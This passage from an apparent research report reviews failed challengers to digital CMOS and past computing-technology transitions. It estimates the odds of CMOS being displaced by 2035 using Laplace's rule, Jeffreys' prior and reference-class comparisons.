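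Physicists at Fermilab, a US particle accelerator laboratory, tried using ETANN to pick out particle tracks, a task where a rough answer within microseconds is more useful than an exact one later. Bell Labs built a chip of the same generation that combined analog multiplication with digital inputs and outputs, and used it to run a network that read handwritten characters.

The difficulty with ETANN was accuracy. No two cells on a chip behaved identically, so a network trained on a computer needed further adjustment after an engineer copied it to the chip. Users had to tune the weights while running the network on that particular chip. Its results were also good to only a few bits, which was enough for running many small networks but too coarse for training them by the usual method, which adds up many tiny corrections.

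Intel stopped selling ETANN in the 1990s, so it counts as "sold and withdrawn". Intel's next neural chip, developed with Nestor, used digital arithmetic. All three kinds of cause contributed to ETANN's withdrawal. Variation between cells was a physical problem, and ordinary processors soon ran the small networks of the day fast enough. Interest in neural networks also declined later in the decade, which gave a sponsor much less reason to continue.

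Later analog designers faced the same barrier. Joneckis, Koester and Alspector surveyed the options for US intelligence agencies in *An Initial Look at Alternative Computing Technologies for the Intelligence Community* (2014). They considered analog computing reasonably mature but its benefits unproven, and noted that it is imprecise and can be hard to set up even for a series of similar problems. They added that digital computing was so dominant that any alternative had to outperform a digital solution to be adopted.

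### Neuromorphic chips

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, built analog circuits that imitated nervous tissue. They used the tiny current that still flows through a transistor below its switching threshold, when digital designers treat it as off. This current rises exponentially with the gate voltage, much as the current through a nerve cell's membrane changes with voltage. In the late 1980s Mead and Misha Mahowald made a silicon retina whose pixels responded to differences in brightness within the image, as cells in the eye do. Mead called such circuits neuromorphic and argued that they could use far less power than digital ones.

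Brain-like efficiency remained the main promise for decades. Joneckis and colleagues still gave it as the motivation in 2014, noting that the brain runs on about 15 watts and that no existing or prospective digital design could match its abilities at that power. But they found two gaps. First, CMOS was well suited to making artificial neurons but had no efficient synapse, the connection between neurons that also stores a weight. Synapses vastly outnumber neurons in a brain, so inefficient ones account for most of a chip's size and power use. Second, researchers had only a limited understanding of how the brain works, and Joneckis and colleagues judged that the neuromorphic designs of the day were based on very little biology.

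Mead's approach survived mainly in sensors. Synaptics, which he co-founded in 1986 to work on neural circuits, succeeded by making touchpads for laptops. Descendants of the silicon retina are sold as cameras whose pixels output only changes in brightness. This niche has lasted, but it is small compared with the market for processors. The best-known large neuromorphic processors, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, still send brief pulses between neurons but calculate digitally, so they are digital CMOS.

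Unlike the earlier cases, neuromorphic computing did not end with a single failure. Its sponsors kept funding it, but the money went to research into what to build.

### The search for a new switch

In the early 2000s the US semiconductor industry began looking for a replacement for the transistor. Victor Zhirnov and three colleagues argued in 2003 that even a completely different device would improve little on the best possible CMOS if it still worked by moving electric charge, because chips can get rid of only so much heat. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral dissertation based on the organisers' documents and interviews, reports that the industry's trade association approved the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI) in 2004. The NRI aimed to discover devices other than CMOS and develop them far enough for industry to adopt by 2020.

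Engineers had several candidates for the new switch:

- Carbon nanotubes are cylinders of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide. A transistor can use one as its channel, but it still works by moving charge. An industry panel decided in 2005 that one-dimensional structures, the group that includes nanotubes, were the only emerging logic technology with a realistic chance.
- Tunnelling transistors aim at a lower voltage. At room temperature an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of extra gate voltage to raise its current tenfold. An "on" current 10,000 times the "off" current therefore takes at least 240 millivolts, which limits how far engineers can cut the power. In a tunnelling transistor the electrons go through a barrier instead of over it, and the limit no longer applies.
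- Spin-based devices store a bit in the direction of magnetisation, which comes from the spin of electrons. They follow Zhirnov's advice most closely and can keep their state with the power off.

The programme was small for its goal. Intel's Paolo Gargini had proposed a research institute with about $600 million a year, mostly from the government. The association chose a network of university centres instead. Through 2012 the US standards agency NIST paid $2.75 million a year and each member company about $1 million, and states and universities added more. Jeff Welser, the first director, told Khan that professors at first did not believe industry wanted such long-term research. They kept proposing ordinary field-effect transistors (FETs) in new materials, although the sponsors had told them, "We want something that's not a FET."

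The proposals were hard to compare because the figures that teams reported for their own devices were unreliable. In 2009 the NRI started a common benchmark. Each team had to explain how its device would perform the same functions, such as adding two numbers, and estimate the circuit's delay, energy and area. The organisers warned that most of the numbers were projections, because few of the devices had working prototypes.

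The projections did not produce a winner. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, spin-based devices were slower than charge-based ones because magnets take time to reverse and the boundaries between magnetised regions move slowly. Devices switched by voltage used less energy than those driven by current. Spin-based devices performed much better in circuits modelled on neurons than in a 32-bit arithmetic unit, which suggested that they would need different kinds of computer. Two Intel researchers found in 2015 that wiring contributed most to both energy and delay in the emerging devices, so a better switch could not improve the whole circuit by the same factor.

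The NRI narrowed its search in 2011. Its Albany centre, for example, went from four device concepts to two, and a new competition in 2012 reduced the number of centres from four to three. Khan concluded in December 2017 that industry, government and academic researchers had not found a successor to the silicon CMOS transistor. A follow-on programme, nCORE, continued the research. Around the same time, Intel described a spin-based device called MESO that it expected to be up to 100 times as energy efficient as CMOS and up to 30 times as fast. Intel's scientists said that several critical materials and techniques still had to be developed, and the company has not brought a MESO processor to market.

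No commercial processor had adopted a new switch by the 2020 date. The closest category is "abandoned before sale," though research on many of the devices continues. Commercial magnetic memory chips do use spin, but they compete with other memories and do no logic.

Khan attributes much of the outcome to institutions and money. DARPA spent $80 million on its "Beyond Silicon" programmes in 2005 and 2006 but had turned to quantum computing by 2012. More money would probably have produced more prototypes, but it seems less likely to have changed the benchmark results, which mostly assumed that the devices would work as designed and still showed none clearly beating CMOS. Silicon also kept improving. The article in Communications of the ACM listed transistors with a gate wrapped all around the channel among the last attempts to prolong CMOS, and chipmakers have since put them into mass production.

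### C3 and the return of superconducting logic

Joneckis and colleagues named superconducting logic, which IBM had dropped in 1983, as the one potentially viable alternative for general digital computing. They estimated that it might cut power use by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their comparison, superconducting switches draw about as much power as CMOS switches, but superconducting circuits use almost no energy to move bits, and moving bits takes most of the energy in a CMOS chip. They also warned that without commercial customers the government would have to pay to scale up the technology, and that it might not be able to afford this alone.

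IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, had commissioned their survey. Its own superconducting programme, Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3), ran for about four years in the mid-2010s with IBM, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon as the main contractors. It originally aimed to cut the power consumption of the largest supercomputers. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, superconducting chips would be 100,000 times as energy efficient as CMOS in operation, but cooling them would reduce that advantage by a factor of 1,000, leaving a hundredfold gain overall.

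IARPA began the programme predicting that superconducting computers would supplant CMOS. In its final year, the programme manager, Marc Manheimer, said that the cost of refrigeration would restrict them to data centres or larger installations, where they "could end up as accelerators to the digital computers already there".

Size was a large part of the problem. Superconducting chips had fewer than 100,000 junctions when CMOS chips had billions of transistors. Shrinking the junctions does not fully solve this, because the storage loops that had troubled IBM's cache do not shrink in proportion. Mikhail Dorojevets, a Stony Brook University professor who worked on superconducting computers, also objected that the technology's headline figures were not representative. The 770 GHz often quoted as its speed came from a single circuit element, and the largest junction counts came from chips with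 thousands of junctions simply connected in a row.

IARPA planned to have NIST test prototype chips from IBM and Northrop Grumman, and then decide whether to pay for a complete 64-bit processor core. No such processor has gone on sale. C3 therefore counts as "abandoned before sale", although other groups are still developing superconducting logic. Circuit density was the main obstacle, and dependence on a single government sponsor added to the difficulty, as Joneckis and colleagues had feared.

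### Where the losing technologies survived

Gallium arsenide failed to displace silicon in computers but kept a large market in radio. Its transistors amplify microwave signals, and phone makers have long used them to drive antennas. Mody's *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials* also lists lasers, light-emitting diodes and some solar cells among the uses of gallium arsenide and similar materials. Superconducting circuits are well established in measurement, and NIST defines the volt with an array of 20,208 Josephson junctions. The Canadian company D-Wave also sells quantum computers built on superconducting chips.

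These uses need far fewer components than a processor, and in each of them a physical property that silicon lacks is worth paying for. In radio, cameras and touchpads, the signal also starts out analog. Analog hardware doesn't have that advantage in a data centre, where numbers start and end in digital memory.

In 1993 Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist who spent much of his career assessing proposals for new kinds of logic, gave a longer list of those that had come and gone. Besides tunnel diodes and Josephson junctions, the list, quoted by Mody, includes logic based on flowing fluids, magnetic cores, combinations of light-emitting and light-sensitive materials, and microwave circuits that vibrate in one of two opposite phases. Campaigne reported that a computer using the last principle at lower frequencies was already working in Japan.

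Landauer thought that such proposals often got more attention than they deserved, because their supporters advertised the advantages while experts who saw the weaknesses had little reason to speak up until late. Huang's hecklers were an exception. If Landauer was right, published forecasts of a successor to silicon lean towards optimism. Bob Ryan's 1990 forecast in the computer magazine Byte was too optimistic. He wrote that by 2000 one or more newer technologies would be a practical alternative to MOS, the type of transistor used in CMOS. Malone quoted the forecast six years later and added that perhaps nobody would find an alternative, in which case the semiconductor revolution would end. Chipmakers have kept improving CMOS in the 30 years since.

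## How often have challengers displaced digital CMOS?

No challenger has displaced digital CMOS yet. Keyes (2001) observed that scientists had promoted various devices as replacements for the transistor and that none had affected computing. In a 2008 passage quoted by Mody, Keyes wrote that no other solid-state device had come to rival the transistor in the roughly forty years since computers stopped using vacuum tubes and relays. In *The Long-lived Transistor*, Keyes (2009) put the period without a successor at half a century.

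The claim is about devices, so it does not cover chips that keep the transistor but give up digital arithmetic, as analog in-memory computing does. It also omits the number of rivals, which a forecast depends on. No winners among 300 attempts would be much stronger evidence against the next one than no winners among three.

### Which attempts to count

The unit of the count is a programme, meaning one sponsor or group of partners trying to get a challenger into computers. A programme qualifies if it meets three conditions:

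- It aimed at general computing or at high-performance logic, including heavy calculation that digital processors would otherwise have done.
- Its money came from beyond a single laboratory, for example from a parent company, a government agency or investors.
- Its outcome is known, because the sponsor stopped, the product left the market or the programme's own deadline passed.

Twelve of the programmes in the historical record above qualify.

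| Programme | Dates | Sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryotron circuits, IBM | 1955–1965 | IBM, NSA | Abandoned before sale |
| Cryotron circuits, General Electric | Late 1950s to about 1962 | General Electric | Abandoned before sale |
| Phase logic | 1954 to early 1960s | Laboratories in the US and Japan | Used in Japan, then dropped |
| Tunnel-diode logic | 1958 to late 1960s | RCA, NSA | Abandoned before sale |
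| Josephson computer, IBM | 1964–1983 | IBM, NSA | Abandoned before sale |
| Josephson computer, Sperry | 1970s–1983 | Sperry | Abandoned before sale |
| Josephson computer, Japan | 1981–1989 | Japanese government | Abandoned before sale |
| Cray-3 (gallium arsenide) | 1985–1995 | Cray Research, later Cray Computer Corporation | One machine delivered, on loan |
| Digital optical computer | About 1985 to 1990s | AT&T | Abandoned before sale |
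| ETANN analog neural chip | 1989 to 1990s | Intel | Sold and withdrawn |
| Search for a new switch (NRI) | 2004 to its 2020 target date | Chip companies, NIST, US states | No device adopted |
| Superconducting logic (C3) | Mid-2010s | IARPA | Abandoned before sale |

None of the twelve challengers displaced its rival. Most never had a product on sale, and the few machines and chips that reached users made up far less than 10% of the world's computing. So none of them met the easier target of a hardware shift either.

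Some of the entries are judgement calls, including phase logic, which goes back to a patent application that John von Neumann filed in 1954. A circuit driven at about twice its natural frequency can settle into an oscillation with either of two opposite phases, which can stand for 0 and 1. *A New Concept in Computing*, an article in an NSA journal, attributes part of the appeal to the large bandwidth of microwave signals. Eiichi Goto had the same idea independently in Japan, where computers of this kind did productive work until transistors overtook them. The closest category for phase logic is "sold and withdrawn".

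The NRI was not a product but a search for the next "switch" or "information element", as Zhirnov describes it in *SRC views on nanoelectronics*. It qualifies because its organisers set a date by which industry should have adopted a new device, and that date has passed.

Today's analog, photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic companies are absent because nobody knows their outcomes. If they counted as failures, every new start-up would make its technology look less likely to succeed. Mead's analog neuromorphic approach is absent because research on it continues. AT&T's small Josephson project is absent because Mody gives its size but doesn't say how it ended. Quantum computers don't meet the first condition. Etiemble expects them to be coprocessors for the few problems on which they are exponentially faster.

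### From zero successes to a probability

Dividing zero successes by twelve attempts gives a probability of zero, which would mean that no challenger could ever win, however good it was. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, avoids this. After S successes in n attempts, it puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

(S + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts with every success rate between 0 and 100% equally likely, then updates on the results. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For twelve failures and no successes, the estimated success rate is 1/14, or 7%.

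A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, adds only half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5/13, or 3.8%. A prior is what a forecaster believes before seeing the evidence. Jeffreys designed his to give consistent answers whether the forecaster works in probabilities or odds.

A third calculation finds how high the true success rate could be before twelve straight failures became surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all twelve fail with probability

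(1 − p)¹²

The chance that all twelve challengers fail is 5% when p, each one's chance of winning, is 22%, so 22% is the exact 95% upper bound on p. Twelve failures are a short record. Even if each challenger had a one-in-five chance of winning, all twelve would fail about 7% of the time.

With 40 failures and no success, Laplace's rule would give 2.4%, Jeffreys' prior 1.2%, and the upper bound would be 7%.

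With so few cases, the starting assumption matters a lot. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies this kind of reasoning to the arrival of AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Davidson's main criticism of Laplace's rule is that it gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious goal. That also looks too high for the cryotron, which had to beat both the transistor and magnetic memory.

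Davidson's remedy is to choose the first challenger's chance of success deliberately. If that chance is 1 in X, and the forecaster still adds one imaginary success, the chance after n failures is 1/(X + n). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. After 12 failures, a forecaster who had given the first challenger a 1 in 10 chance would give the next one 1 in 22, or 4.5%. One who had started at 1 in 50 would be at 1.6%.

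The biologist J. B. S. Haldane went further in the same direction by reserving some belief for the possibility that the event never happens. Wagenmakers (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, argues that Haldane's rule and its variants fit intuition better than Laplace's. Suppose a forecaster initially puts half of their belief on "no challenger can ever win" and spreads the other half evenly over the possible success rates, as Laplace did. Twelve failures reduce the belief that winning is possible to 1 in 14. If it is possible, the next attempt has a 1 in 14 chance, so the overall chance is 1 in 196, or about 0.5%. Half seems far too much to put on "never", however, because nothing in physics prevents another technology from replacing CMOS, which itself replaced an earlier one.

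### Counting years instead of programmes

The figures so far give the chance that the next programme succeeds, but a forecast for 2035 needs the chance that at least one programme succeeds by then. One way to estimate that is to count the years in which CMOS has remained dominant.

CMOS had taken over most computing by about 1990, and IBM moved its products from bipolar chips to CMOS in the early 1990s. No challenger has displaced CMOS in the roughly 36 years since 1990, and nine years remain until the end of 2035. If each year counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of at least one displacement in those nine years.

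Using one year as the trial length is arbitrary, though. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52%. Similarly, dividing the 36 years of CMOS dominance into four nine-year trials would give 17% instead of 20%.

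Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary choice by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years becomes

1 / (1 + t/T)

With T = 36 and t = 9, the chance of no displacement is 80%, so the chance of displacement is 20%. Jeffreys' prior uses half an imaginary success instead of a whole one, so the chance of no displacement is the square root of the same expression, or 89%, and the chance of displacement is a little over 10%. The starting date makes only a modest difference. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of displacement is 18% if CMOS dominance began in 1985 and about 22% if it began in 1995.

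These results look very different from 7% and 3.8%, but most of the gap comes from the question. Suppose the twelve failures had been spread evenly over the 36 years, so that three more programmes would finish in the next nine. Laplace's rule puts the chance that at least one of the next m programmes succeeds, after n failures, at

m / (n + m + 1)

For n = 12 and m = 3, that is 3/16, or 19%. With 40 past failures and ten future programmes, it is 10/51, or 20%. The number of past cases almost cancels out because a longer list of failures also implies more attempts to come, so the result depends mainly on the length of the forecast period relative to the period the record covers.

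The twelve programmes were spread over more than 60 years, so the same pace would bring about two more by 2035. The chance that at least one of those two displaces digital CMOS is 13% under Laplace's rule and 7% under Jeffreys' prior. If the four families of hardware now in development each counted as one programme that finished by 2035, the chances would be 24% and 13%.

Counting years works even if some failures have been forgotten, because the calculation depends only on whether a displacement happened. It also makes use of unfinished programmes, since any of them could already have displaced digital CMOS. But it assumes that the next nine years will resemble the past 36. Davidson found that counting researchers or computing power instead of years raised his forecast for AI by a factor of two to four, because both were growing quickly. Counting spending on alternative AI hardware could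 have a similar effect.

Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their rule is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. For human-level AI, Davidson favoured a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, partly by comparison with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. A successor to CMOS fits that description. With Davidson's formula, that range gives a 1% to 6% chance of displacement in the nine years to 2035. The lower end looks too pessimistic, since computing changed its main type of switch several times during the twentieth century. About 5% to 10% is therefore a reasonable starting point for displacement by 2035, before any adjustment for AI. Laplace's 20% is hard to defend because it starts from an unrealistically hopeful assumption.

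### Forgotten failures

Famous failures are easier to find than obscure ones. IBM's Josephson programme left archives, patents and veterans willing to talk to historians, while small projects often ended without an announcement. Mody observes that historians have paid almost no attention to electronic materials other than silicon. Landauer (1996) adds that the record of failure is also thin because an unusual technology's supporters organise its conferences and special issues.

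A search is much less likely to miss a success than a failure, because a technology that displaced CMOS would be in every computer. The count of zero successes is therefore more reliable than the count of twelve programmes, and a fuller search would lower the estimated chance of success per programme.

Many other technologies could be considered for a longer list. Landauer's list of abandoned logic proposals includes at least four that are not in the table. Keyes counts resonant tunnelling devices among the large, well-funded efforts that failed. In 1992 he also named single-electron transistors, cellular automata and molecular electronics as proposals that lacked essential properties of a computer device. Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* reported that IBM was investigating carbon nanotubes and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as materials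 for computing. Some of these would fail the conditions on funding or known outcome. Nobody has compiled the full list, so forty is only a guess at its length.

However, adding small projects might make the estimate less relevant. If they failed for lack of money, they are weak evidence about a programme with hundreds of millions of dollars. The better-documented cases may be closer in funding to today's companies.

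The definition of a challenger also leaves out some successes, because people still call chips CMOS after chipmakers adopt a new material or transistor shape. Mody argues that electronics has usually changed through hybrids, with old and new technology side by side for years. IBM's highly successful System/360 used a hybrid of separate components and integrated circuits. According to Etiemble, engineers also combined bipolar and CMOS transistors on one chip until CMOS could do the job alone and the extra manufacturing cost was no longer justified. A count of complete displacements would miss such hybrids, so the hardware-shift target measures the share of the work that analog or optical parts do.

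### Rivals that never faced CMOS

Seven of the twelve programmes had ended by 1989. They competed mainly with magnetic memory, early transistors and bipolar silicon. They show that silicon was hard to beat but are not direct evidence about CMOS.

Including the challengers to bipolar silicon also creates a bias. MOS, the transistor type on which CMOS is based, challenged bipolar silicon in the 1960s and won. A list that includes the failed challengers but omits MOS makes success look too rare. One consistent correction is to count only the five programmes that competed with CMOS, which gives 14% under Laplace's rule and 8% under Jeffreys' prior. The other is to keep all twelve and add MOS as a thirteenth, successful case, which gives 13% and 11%. Either correction roughly doubles the Laplace figure and more than doubles the Jeffreys figure.

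The total also depends on whether the cases are projects, companies or technologies. Japan's Josephson programme can count as one case or as three (NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi), and IARPA's C3 programme can count as one case or as three contractors. Splitting both raises the total to sixteen but adds no evidence about whether the technology works. Grouping programmes by technology lowers the total to eight, since IBM, Sperry, Japan and IARPA, for example, were all trying to make Josephson logic work.

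| What counts as a case | Cases | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys' prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes that competed with CMOS | 5 | 14% | 8.3% | 45% |
| Technologies | 8 | 10% | 5.6% | 31% |
| All programmes | 12 | 7.1% | 3.8% | 22% |
| Companies, where several took part | 16 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 17% |
| Hypothetical fuller list | 40 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 7.2% |

Freitas-Groff faced the same difficulty in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* when estimating the chance that an invention causes human extinction. No invention has done so, and Jeffreys' prior gave estimates from 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on which inventions counted as threatening and whether they were counted singly or in categories. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits its argument. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that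 the exercise shows which class someone has to accept to reach a high or low estimate. For challengers to digital CMOS, a forecaster needs either a long list of smaller projects or a sceptical prior to get a chance below 3% per programme. To get one above 10%, the forecaster has to disregard nearly everything before 1990 or count MOS as a successful challenger.

Only one of the twelve programmes in the table, ETANN, kept CMOS manufacturing but gave up digital arithmetic, as analog in-memory chips do today. With one failure and no successes in that class, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1/3 chance of success, and Jeffreys' prior gives 1/4. Those figures come almost entirely from the prior, so the record of past challengers is much weaker evidence about analog in-memory computing than about new devices such as Josephson junctions.

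### Shared causes of failure

The upper bound assumes that the twelve programmes were independent tests, but six of them used superconducting circuits. IBM and the intelligence agencies NSA and IARPA repeatedly sponsored programmes. Sperry's project was mainly a hedge against IBM's success, so its failure adds little to the evidence from IBM's.

The technologies also shared weaknesses. In 1985 Keyes listed the requirements for a good computer device in *Science*, and Spencer (1986) summarised them for an online discussion group in *computer devices*. The device must suit mass production, with thousands on one chip, and have the qualities the tunnel diode lacked, such as high gain and an output that doesn't disturb the input.

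Silicon transistors do all of this well. According to Spencer, optical logic had low gain, components that varied too much, and outputs that could drive few other gates. Josephson junctions also had low gain and were sensitive to manufacturing differences. Gallium arsenide transistors worked properly as switches, but the material had no equivalent of silicon dioxide, the stable insulating layer that forms easily on silicon. The voltage at which the transistors switched was also sensitive to the composition and thickness of one layer.

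All the challengers also competed against silicon, so if it had improved more slowly, several programmes might have done better at once. Etiemble argues from the history of digital electronics that a new technology must perform at least ten times better than the dominant one to replace it. In its 1980 study, IBM promised a three- to sixfold gain from Josephson logic, and Cray expected a threefold gain from gallium arsenide.

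Statisticians can express such dependence as an effective number of cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if all programmes must succeed or fail together. A correlation of 0.2 would make the twelve cases equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. Laplace's rule would then give 17%, Jeffreys' prior about 11%, and the upper bound would rise to 55%. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate a correlation from twelve identical outcomes.

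Dependence between trials doesn't always improve a new challenger's prospects. The record is strong evidence against a challenger that shares the old weaknesses, and its chances may be below 7%. Most of the twelve failures are only weak evidence about a challenger that avoids those weaknesses. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the causes of past failures still apply, which can't be done by counting alone. Davidson defends the method on related grounds, arguing that treating progress as a series of independent trials can be useful even if the assumption isn't literally true, as long as the resulting probability distribution is reasonable.

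### Cancelled technologies can return

"Abandoned" describes a programme at the time its sponsor stopped funding it. Landauer, who had supported a serious examination of Josephson logic, wrote that companies discard such technologies with the "knowledge that the decision may not last forever". Mody notes that interest in Josephson computing did revive as progress in silicon slowed, and IARPA's C3 was one result. In 2023 Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist who helped to establish modern chip design, was again urging the United States to invest in superconducting circuits, according to Slashdot's *A Tech Industry Pioneer Sees a Way for the US To Lead*. He and a colleague argued that the country that best seized the opportunity would have the best computers for decades.

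A revival can count as a new programme, as C3 does in the table, but the new team inherits materials, measurements and lessons from earlier attempts, along with the same physical limits. It may also face a competitor that is improving more slowly. Several attempts at superconducting logic have failed, and its density was still far below that of CMOS by the 2010s, so repeated revivals are not in themselves a sign of progress.

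CMOS is the best example of a cancelled technology that later succeeded. Mody reports that IBM helped develop CMOS transistors and then dropped them, until the rest of the industry forced the company to take them up again. Anyone judging CMOS by IBM's decision to drop it would have counted it as a failure.

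## When has one computing technology replaced another?

At least six dominant computing technologies have lost their main use to a rival. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, silicon replaced germanium, CMOS replaced bipolar silicon, and memory chips replaced magnetic cores. GPUs replaced CPUs for training neural networks, and flash memory replaced hard disks in phones and laptops. A forecast based only on failed challengers leaves these cases out. All six winners had a serious weakness when they first went on sale.

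### Vacuum tubes to transistors

Transistors, invented in 1947, replaced vacuum tubes even though electrons travel faster through a vacuum than through a solid. Fowler (1997), in *On Some Modern Uses of the Electron in Logic and Memory*, recalls an engineer who went back to tubes in the early 1950s because of that difference in speed. The engineer had overlooked size. Transistors later became so small that the shorter distance electrons had to cross more than made up for their lower speed.

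Early transistors also cost more than tubes, so they sold first where buyers would pay extra for small size and long battery life. In 1952 Sonotone introduced a $229.50 hearing aid that contained one transistor and two tubes. By 1954, 97% of hearing aids used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, helped by giving hearing-aid makers free licences, as PBS's *Hearing Aid* reports, and within months a competitor was selling a model for $74.50. *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronic Miniturization* (2022) describes the hearing aid as a testbed for mass production and component lifetime. Its circuits were simple, and because it was then a luxury product, makers could add expensive parts without worrying much about the price.

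Computer makers had other reasons to switch. *Semiconductor Logic Technology in IBM* (Rymaszewski, Walsh and Leehan, 1981) describes early transistors as "hardly cost-competitive" with tubes. But transistors failed less often, and because they had no hot cathode, they ran cooler. Engineers could therefore pack them closer together, which shortened the wires and made the whole machine faster. In 1957 IBM decided that its new commercial machines would no longer rely mainly on tubes, according to History of Information. The change in computers took about a decade from the transistor's invention, but tubes survived in high-power radio equipment and some audio amplifiers.

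### Germanium to silicon

Manufacturers made all transistors from germanium until 1954. Germanium was easier to work with than silicon, and electrons move about twice as fast in it. But germanium transistors leaked more current when switched off, which is a serious flaw for computer logic, and they worked only between 0 and 70°C. The Computer History Museum's *1954* gives a range of −55 to 125°C for silicon. Bell Labs made a silicon transistor in January 1954 but considered the process unattractive for production. Later that year, Texas Instruments became the first company to sell one.

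The armed services had supported silicon research because they needed electronics that could withstand heat, but silicon won the rest of the market because of its oxide. This insulating layer protects the surface and can serve as a stencil for adding other elements to selected areas. Seidenberg (1997) argues in *From Germanium to Silicon* that the oxide was the main cause of the switch from germanium, because it led to the manufacturing process behind the integrated circuit.

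Accounts of when silicon overtook germanium in transistors differ by a few years. The Computer History Museum's *Switching to Silicon* says most transistors were silicon by 1960, Fowler puts the change between 1960 and 1962, and Seidenberg finds that most designers of computer logic preferred germanium until 1960. In each account, silicon overtook germanium less than ten years after silicon transistors first went on sale.

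### Magnetic cores to memory chips

From 1955 to 1975 the main memory of large computers was made of magnetic cores, tiny rings that each stored one bit and kept it when the power was off. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to make memory chips instead. *The Intel 1103* (Sideris, 1973) reports that they reviewed the popular chip designs and concluded that none could catch up quickly with the falling cost of cores. They chose a newer kind of MOS chip and a memory cell with three transistors, which stored three to four times as many bits in the same area as conventional cells.

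The result was the 1103, a chip that held 1,024 bits and went on sale in 1970. Unlike a core, it lost its data when the power went off, and the computer had to refresh the data regularly even when the power was on. It also needed three clock signals that overlapped precisely. Intel wrote a 28-page note on its operation, with many warnings about conditions that could make it malfunction. Intel's sales manager joked that customers hated the chip but used it.

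Engineers put up with the chip because of its price. Intel introduced it at $60, or nearly 6 cents a bit, and expected the average price to fall to $4 in 1973, or 0.4 cents a bit. The Computer History Museum's *1970* gives a price of 1 cent a bit for 1970, so large customers may have paid much less than $60. The computer maker Honeywell had helped test the designs and picked the more conservative one, partly because other manufacturers could copy it easily. Intel's sales manager counted 18 companies making unlicensed copies before giving up the count.

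Memory chips had earlier sold in small numbers where speed or low power mattered most. IBM used a 16-bit chip in a supercomputer, and RCA made a CMOS memory for the US Air Force in 1968, according to the Computer History Museum's *Memory Integrated Circuits*. Large computers using the 1103 began shipping in quantity in mid-1972. Even in 1973, Intel's expected sales of six million chips were small compared with the number of bits sold as cores, but within a few years chips had taken over from cores.

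Two of the failed challengers, IBM's cryotron and RCA's tunnel diode, had also been proposed as replacements for magnetic memory. At least three technologies were therefore candidates to replace it, and the one that succeeded was made of silicon.

### How slow CMOS overtook fast bipolar

By 1964, MOS chips were slower than bipolar chips but held more transistors and cost less to make, according to Etiemble. The speed gap was still large in 1981, when Rymaszewski and colleagues reported that the best bipolar memory chips delivered a bit in well under 10 nanoseconds. Memory chips with field-effect transistors, the family that includes MOS, held ten times as many bits but took 10 to 30 times as long.

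IBM therefore used each type of chip where it was strongest, with MOS in main memories, microprocessors and small systems, and bipolar in large computers. Field-effect transistors were also simple enough to make that IBM's product laboratories could afford their own prototype production lines. Rymaszewski and colleagues expected an era of Josephson junctions to follow eventually, and their paper gives no sign that CMOS would take over IBM's fastest machines.

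CMOS had its own early customers, who cared more about low power than speed. Besides the Air Force memory, CMOS was used in digital watches and pocket calculators, whose batteries had to last for months. Personal computers then created a much larger market. Etiemble notes that between 1986 and 2003, the clock speed of Intel's processors rose about 200-fold and their performance on a standard test about 1,000-fold.

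Heat became a problem for bipolar chips. *The History of the Mainframe*, a presentation by retired IBM engineers Guadagno, Nasser and Price, puts the heat from one module of bipolar chips at about 2,700 watts. IBM cooled such modules with water. Bipolar performance was doubling only about every four years, while CMOS performance doubled every 18 months. IBM also could not afford to build the next bipolar factory.

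IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS one in 1994. The CMOS machine was much slower, at 66 million instructions per second (MIPS) compared with 405 for IBM's largest system in 1993, according to Guadagno and colleagues. IBM kept selling bipolar machines to customers who needed the speed and offered a way to link several CMOS machines. According to IBM, most of the mainframe capacity it shipped in 1994 was still bipolar. CMOS machines matched the last bipolar system's performance in 1997, and the next model more than doubled it in 1998 (Slegel and Averill, 1999).

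By then CMOS machines needed far fewer chips and much less power and floor space. Guadagno and colleagues compare two ten-processor machines of similar speed. The bipolar machine had 5,960 chips, drew 144 kilovolt-amperes of power and took up about 670 square feet, while the CMOS machine had 30 chips, drew 5 kilovolt-amperes and took up about 50 square feet.

A slower technology overtakes a faster one if it improves more quickly for long enough. If the leader is G times as fast, and the challenger's performance doubles every a years and the leader's every b years, the challenger catches up after

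t = log₂(G) / (1/a − 1/b)

In 1994 IBM's bipolar machines were about six times as fast as its CMOS machine. If CMOS speed doubles every 18 months and bipolar speed every four years, the formula gives just over six years for CMOS to catch up. With the slower doubling times that IBM staff gave the Dutch magazine Computable, two years and five years, it gives nearly nine. IBM closed the gap in only three years, partly because it stopped developing bipolar machines. If bipolar speed stays constant, 1/b is zero, and an 18-month doubling time for CMOS gives about four years.

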